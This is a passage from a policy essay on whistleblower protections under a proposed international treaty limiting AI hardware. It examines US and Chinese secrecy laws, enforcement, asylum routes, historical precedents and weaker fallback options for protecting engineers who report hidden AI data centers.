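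American law protects some people who report secret wrongdoing, but only if they report it to certain recipients. Section 3234 of title 50 protects intelligence employees who lawfully tell an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but it lists no international body. Executive Order 13526 may be little help to someone exposing a treaty violation, even though it forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. Courts are reluctant to let defendants second-guess classification decisions, and section 793 of title 18 does not require the information to be classified.

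Ratifying the treaty would not automatically change these laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a binding international commitment may not be enforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Court noted that the relevant article of the UN Charter says states "undertake" to comply, not that they "shall" or "must". The version of Article X on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, uses "shall" where the MIRI draft has only "prohibit and prevent". This is slightly stronger, but both versions address governments rather than judges, so an engineer would be unwise to rely on either unless Congress had passed such a law.

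A president could provide some protection by issuing an executive order that authorises reports to the CTB, since the executive branch largely decides who is entitled to receive defence information. But the next president could revoke the order, and the engineer needs protection that will last for decades, so Congress would have to write an exception into the criminal law.

### How Chinese law would treat the same report

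A Chinese engineer who reported an undeclared military data center would be in at least as much danger. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" to an organization or person outside the country. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, rising to life in especially serious cases. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the crime does particularly grave harm to the state.

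The word "intelligence" makes this law broader than it first appears. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines it as information that affects national security or interests and that is not yet public or should not become public. So even if Beijing declassified the location of AI chips, a prosecutor could still call an engineer's report intelligence.

Article 4 of China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, defines espionage to include working with almost any foreign organisation to provide secrets, intelligence or other material related to national security. The organisation does not have to be a spy agency, so the definition could cover giving such material to a treaty inspectorate.

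Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to expose officials who break the law and forbids retaliation against citizens who use it. Article 254 of the Criminal Law makes such retaliation by officials a crime. But the constitutional right concerns complaints to Chinese state organs, so an engineer who used it to report the army's data center would be reporting to the same government that owns the data center.

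The table lists the main changes both countries would need to make. None would take long to draft, but persuading either legislature to pass them would be harder.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Necessary change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 U.S.C. § 793 | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years | Make the inspectorate entitled to receive protected reports |
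| 18 U.S.C. § 794 | Giving defence information to a foreign government or citizen, directly or indirectly | Life, or death in limited cases | Exclude protected reports, even if the inspectorate later shares them |
| 50 U.S.C. § 783 | A federal employee giving classified information to a foreign government's agent | 10 years | Write a permanent authorisation into the statute |
| China's Criminal Law, Articles 111 and 113 | Illegally providing secrets or intelligence abroad | Life, or death in the gravest cases | State that a protected report is lawful, and exclude it from "intelligence" |
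| China's Criminal Law, Article 398 | Leaking state secrets | 7 years | Add the same exception |
| China's Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Working with foreign organisations to provide secrets or related material | Criminal penalties, or detention and fines in lesser cases | Exclude contact with the inspectorate |

The other members could check whether a state had made these changes before the treaty took effect. The model nuclear treaty in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) has a useful procedure for this. Each state would have to tell the new agency which laws it had passed, publicise the treaty's requirements and include them in staff training. Inspectors could then ask a few engineers at declared sites whether anybody had told them about their right to report.

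Leaving states to make the changes later would be risky. Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* cites a UN finding that 70% of the countries that ratified the Convention against Corruption lacked strong enough protections for people who report corruption. That convention requires states only to consider such protections, so a firm duty to adopt them might work better.

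It is also much easier to verify that a state has passed a law than that it obeys the law. The United States and China both hold some or all of a secrets trial behind closed doors. An American engineer would at least have an independent judge to apply a new exception, while a Chinese engineer would depend on courts that answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders might have ordered the violation.

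### Who would enforce the promise?

Under the MIRI draft, mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty, and Article XI lets the Executive Council respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions". None of these would free an imprisoned whistleblower or compensate their family. Protective Actions are limited to preventing the development of superintelligence, so other states could not lawfully use them just to rescue a whistleblower.

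The council would also have to rule against the state, and the United States or China could presumably block the ruling, just as either could veto an inspection.

International courts have sometimes done better. Constantin Bucur worked for Romania's intelligence service and revealed in 1996 that it was tapping telephones illegally. A Romanian court gave him a two-year suspended sentence. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression and ordered Romania to compensate him. So states can accept an outside court's judgment about their security services. But Bucur waited 17 years for that ruling, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's authority.

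Another precedent is the immunity that the United Nations gives to experts working on its behalf. Romania's communist government stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert writing a UN human rights report, from travelling to present it. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that an expert's immunity applies even against the expert's own country, unless that country has made a valid reservation. A treaty could give whistleblowers similar immunity for their reports. Mazilu's case also shows the limits of this idea, because that month's revolution freed him, not the court's opinion.

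When nobody can compel a government to stop punishing people for reporting, an inspectorate may only be able to publicise the punishment. In September 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport on her way to a human rights training course in Geneva. She had been demanding that citizens have a say in China's reports to the UN. She fell seriously ill in detention and died the following March. When campaigners tried to hold a minute's silence for her at the UN Human Rights Council, China objected. The UN Secretary-General publishes a yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN, which creates a record but can't force anyone's release.

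A consequence tied to the chips might deter governments more. If a state arrested someone who had reported a site, inspectors could gain the right to visit that site without a vote, and the arrest would then expose what the government was trying to hide. An anonymous whistleblower could give a relative abroad their codename from the reporting system. If the whistleblower disappeared, the relative could use the codename to prove who had sent the report.

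This rule would need safeguards. A rival's agent could name a secret base that had no AI chips, hoping that an arrest would trigger an inspection there. Independent reviewers could require other evidence that the site held chips before applying the rule. Even with that safeguard, a government might accept an inspection in order to frighten its other engineers out of reporting, especially if it could move the chips before making the arrest.

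Political leaders could make it harder for subordinates to claim that they were only protecting secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that leaders publicly encourage whistleblowing and declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even under orders. As a precedent, it cites CIA Director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled almost 700 pages, so an order from the top can get employees to report. But the employees were reporting to their own director, and the CIA kept most of the collection secret until 2007.

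### Could a whistleblower get asylum?

If no one can restrain the government, the whistleblower may have to leave the country. Article X requires every member to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other humanitarian protection, provide travel documents, and help them travel safely.

Existing refugee law would help some whistleblowers, but it was not written for them. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Scher and colleagues think the convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers.

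Every country has secrecy laws, and prosecution under them isn't necessarily persecution, so someone fleeing an ordinary trial is not normally a refugee. A claim to refugee status is stronger if the punishment would be excessive, or if the government is using the law to punish a political opinion.

Courts have accepted that exposing official wrongdoing can express a political opinion. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), a US appeals court held that a Philippine customs officer's reports about corrupt superiors could count as political activity. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion that year in *Klinko*, a case about a Ukrainian businessman who had complained about official corruption. A technician who exposed the army's hidden chips could make the same argument, but neither case involved military secrets. Someone who reported only for an award might struggle to show any political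 opinion.

People who took part in the violation could also be denied refuge, because the convention excludes anyone if there is serious reason to think they have committed a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore extending that crime to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Without an exception for whistleblowers, some of the best witnesses to a secret project could then lose their right to refuge.

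Countries could avoid these uncertainties by giving treaty whistleblowers a separate right to asylum in national law. The United States made a comparable change in 1996, when Congress amended the definition of a refugee so that people who had resisted forced abortion or sterilisation counted as victims of political persecution. The amendment was aimed largely at China's one-child policy.

#### Visas for defectors and scientists

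The United States has also admitted people with secret knowledge outside the normal asylum system. Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949 lets the government give permanent residence to foreigners whose admission would serve national security or the national intelligence mission, even if immigration law would normally exclude them. The limit is 100 people a year, including relatives. If each informant brought a partner and two children, only 25 informants could come each year.

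The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced weapons work. Spouses and children did not count towards the limit, and applicants did not need a job offer. Congress wanted to gain the scientists' skills and keep other governments from getting them. The scientists did not have to reveal a violation, so the act is a better precedent for quick resettlement than for protecting informants.

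There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many people used either route. The CIA does not publish annual totals. Congress revived the scientists' programme in 2002 and raised its limit to 950, which suggests that there had been real demand but does not show how many people came.

A treaty would need to guarantee whistleblowers resettlement places that don't depend on one government's current policy, because an engineer deciding whether to report can't know what that policy will be when they need to flee. The United States, for example, lowered its annual refugee ceiling from 125,000 in fiscal year 2025 to 7,500 in fiscal year 2026.

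If an American engineer found refuge in China, or a Chinese engineer in the United States, the home government could easily call them a spy. A country with no large AI industry might be a better host, as long as it could protect the engineer from foreign agents.

### Getting out, and those who stay

People usually have to leave their country to get asylum, but those who know most about secret military projects are often the least able to leave. China's state secrets law requires people with access to secrets to get permission before going abroad, and restricts them for a period after they change jobs. Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the authorities can stop any citizen from leaving if they think that person might endanger national security once abroad.

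Article X forbids restrictions on a whistleblower's movement, but an engineer who invoked that right at the airport would reveal to the border police that they had made a report. A travel document from another country does not solve this problem, though it can help someone cross borders after leaving home. It would have been useful to Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who leaked surveillance files to journalists in 2013. The United States cancelled his passport, and he spent more than a month in the transit area of a Moscow airport. During that time, the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna after several European countries reportedly closed their airspace to it because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. Safe conduct therefore requires cooperation from both the destination country and the countries along the route.

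The UN tried to help weapons scientists leave Iraq just before the 2003 war. Security Council Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview Iraqis privately, inside or outside the country, and help them and their families travel. The US Senate passed a bill offering visas to Iraqi scientists who provided reliable information, but it never became law. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, was wary of the idea and said his team was not a "defection agency".

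By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. None seems to have left Iraq for an interview before the invasion began two weeks later. The programme had only a few months, and Saddam Hussein's government was unusually brutal, but an explicit right to leave, backed by the Security Council and the threat of war, still persuaded very few people. The refusals were also poor evidence of a hidden arsenal, since Iraq turned out to have none left.

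Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors interview AI developers in neutral places and guarantee their safety. If many employees routinely had to attend such interviews abroad, one who wanted asylum would have an ordinary reason to travel. A government could respond by keeping the employee's children in the country.

The main weakness of any plan that relies on whistleblowers leaving the country is that the state can punish relatives who stay. Chen Guangcheng, a blind Chinese activist, escaped from house arrest in 2012 and took refuge in the US embassy in Beijing. After the two governments negotiated, he left for New York with his wife and children, but his nephew stayed behind. A Chinese court sentenced the nephew to more than three years in prison over a fight with officials who had burst into the family's home after the escape. Article X's protection of family members and associates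 would have made that sentence a possible treaty violation, but China would still have decided whether to release him.

Article X and the *Verifying Restrictions* paper propose offering asylum to the whistleblower's whole family, which is better than protecting the whistleblower alone. But most people have relatives who can't or won't move, such as elderly parents, and the more people a whistleblower tries to take, the more likely someone is to notice the preparations. Staying anonymous will protect many insiders better than asylum would.

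### Would this be licensed espionage?

A government could object that the treaty would require it to protect people who give military secrets to its rivals. The wording of Article X supports this objection because it covers anyone who informs "the coalition or a Party". A Chinese engineer who told the CIA directly where a hidden cluster was would have the same protection as one who told the CTB. The United States would likewise have to protect an American who reported a hidden cluster to China's Ministry of State Security.

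Baker and colleagues think that states may see a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, unlike espionage, and may therefore agree to steps such as letting employees talk privately to inspectors. A programme could earn that legitimacy if both sides had agreed on who could receive reports and what the reports could contain. A promise to protect someone who meets a foreign intelligence officer is much less likely to seem legitimate.

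States have come to accept spying they once opposed. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and imprisoned its pilot. Twelve years later, the two countries agreed in arms control treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites, partly because each wanted to watch the other. States could make a similar bargain not to punish whistleblowers. But leaders may find this much harder to accept than satellites, because it requires them to let their own citizens disobey them.

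They would also have reason to doubt the inspectors. In 1999 American officials told reporters that US spies had worked under cover on the UN inspection teams in Iraq. The revelations badly damaged trust in the inspectorate, which the Security Council replaced later that year. A body that met privately with engineers from secret laboratories would attract intelligence services even more, because they could use the meetings to find people to recruit. The *Verifying Restrictions* paper therefore seems too optimistic when it describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive, with "little risk of co-option" by people who want to misuse it.

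An officer might tell an engineer that the treaty protected any contact with inspectors, then ask for weapon designs. The treaty could guard against this by protecting only the report of a violation, so the state could still prosecute the engineer for handing over the designs. But the state might then falsely accuse every whistleblower of disclosing more than the violation. An independent panel would have to compare the report with the charges, and the state would have to show the panel evidence it considered secret.

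Honest reports can expose legitimate secrets too. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows special arrangements for sensitive military data centers, and a technician may not know that the CTB already monitors a site under such an arrangement. Reporting the site would reveal its location to more people for no benefit. If a few officials with security clearance first checked each report against the confidential register, they could close such cases without passing the location on.

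A hostile government might also plant a false whistleblower. The informant could send inspectors to a military base that the government wanted to see, waste one of the year's inspections, or accept asylum in order to spy abroad. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently, which removes one motive for lying but does little to deter a spy whom the government already pays.

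Too much suspicion can harm genuine informants. Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1964. The CIA suspected that Moscow had sent him and confined him for more than three years before accepting that he was probably genuine. An inspectorate should be able to check a claim about forty servers without deciding whether the informant is genuine. Asylum officials can investigate the informant separately, but they should not delay protection from prosecution while they do so.

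Some states might refuse to sign a treaty that protects whistleblowers. Even countries without nuclear weapons left such protection out of the 2017 treaty banning those weapons, which is some evidence for this concern. The United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol only with an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. A similar exclusion in a chip treaty would remove protection when the government was the violator.

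Scher and colleagues reply that states would join only once they were seriously worried about superintelligence. A government that feared a rival's secret project would want that rival's whistleblowers protected, and could get this only by protecting its own. But each side might think the arrangement favored the other. American officials might expect more reports from their own relatively open society, while Chinese officials might expect Western visas and money to persuade more of their engineers to report.

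### What states might accept instead

If negotiators could not agree on all of Article X, they could protect the reporting of fewer kinds of information. A short list might include the address of a suspected site, the approximate number and type of chips, who owns them, and when they arrived or left. Governments could still keep the models, the code and the purpose of the computing secret. Each state would amend its secrecy laws so that the listed facts could never be secret from the inspectorate.

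Inspectors would lose little from this, because the listed facts are mostly what they need to find a cluster. West Germany went further in one respect in 1968, when it excluded facts that breach an arms control agreement from the definition of a state secret. The list would help less at a hidden military base, where the address might be the most sensitive fact. A technician could also easily include a detail that isn't on the list. A form with a separate box for each permitted fact would make that less likely.

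States could also limit immunity to reports made directly to the inspectorate. Telling a newspaper or a foreign government would remain a crime. This answers much of the espionage objection and resembles American law, which already protects some reports of classified wrongdoing to particular recipients. But a whistleblower would have nowhere else to go if the inspectorate ignored the report. States would also have to drop the rule that makes the CTB forward every report to Washington and Beijing.

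A still weaker option is to monitor the welfare of people known to have reported. Inspectors could meet them in private every few months, check that they still had their jobs and ask about their families. The MIRI draft already allows monitoring of some AI researchers' employment. Another government could use the draft's dispute procedure to ask where a missing engineer was, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. The draft also suggests that a researcher's home state might oversee research interviews to prevent misconduct, but no official from that state should attend a welfare check.

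| Option | What the state gives up | What it does for the whistleblower | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Article X | The power to punish reports of violations, whether to the coalition or to another member | Broad protection, with asylum and cover for relatives | States may see it as licensed espionage |
| Short list of reportable facts | Secrecy about where chips are and how many there are | Makes a simple report lawful | One extra detail could lead to prosecution |
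| Immunity only for reports to the inspectorate | The power to punish reports made through one channel | Gives a clear lawful route | Depends entirely on the inspectorate's honesty and secrecy |
| Welfare monitoring | The ability to mistreat known whistleblowers unnoticed | May reveal an arrest quickly | Cannot prevent the arrest or help someone who must stay anonymous |

A state could combine the first two of the weaker options by granting immunity for reporting a short list of facts to a single recipient. This would leave most of its secrecy law unchanged, and probably has the best chance of being accepted by both the United States and China. Welfare monitoring alone would be a poor substitute, because a government might still arrest the engineer if it expected only a question from inspectors within a few days. The engineer would also have had to give up anonymity to qualify for the checks.
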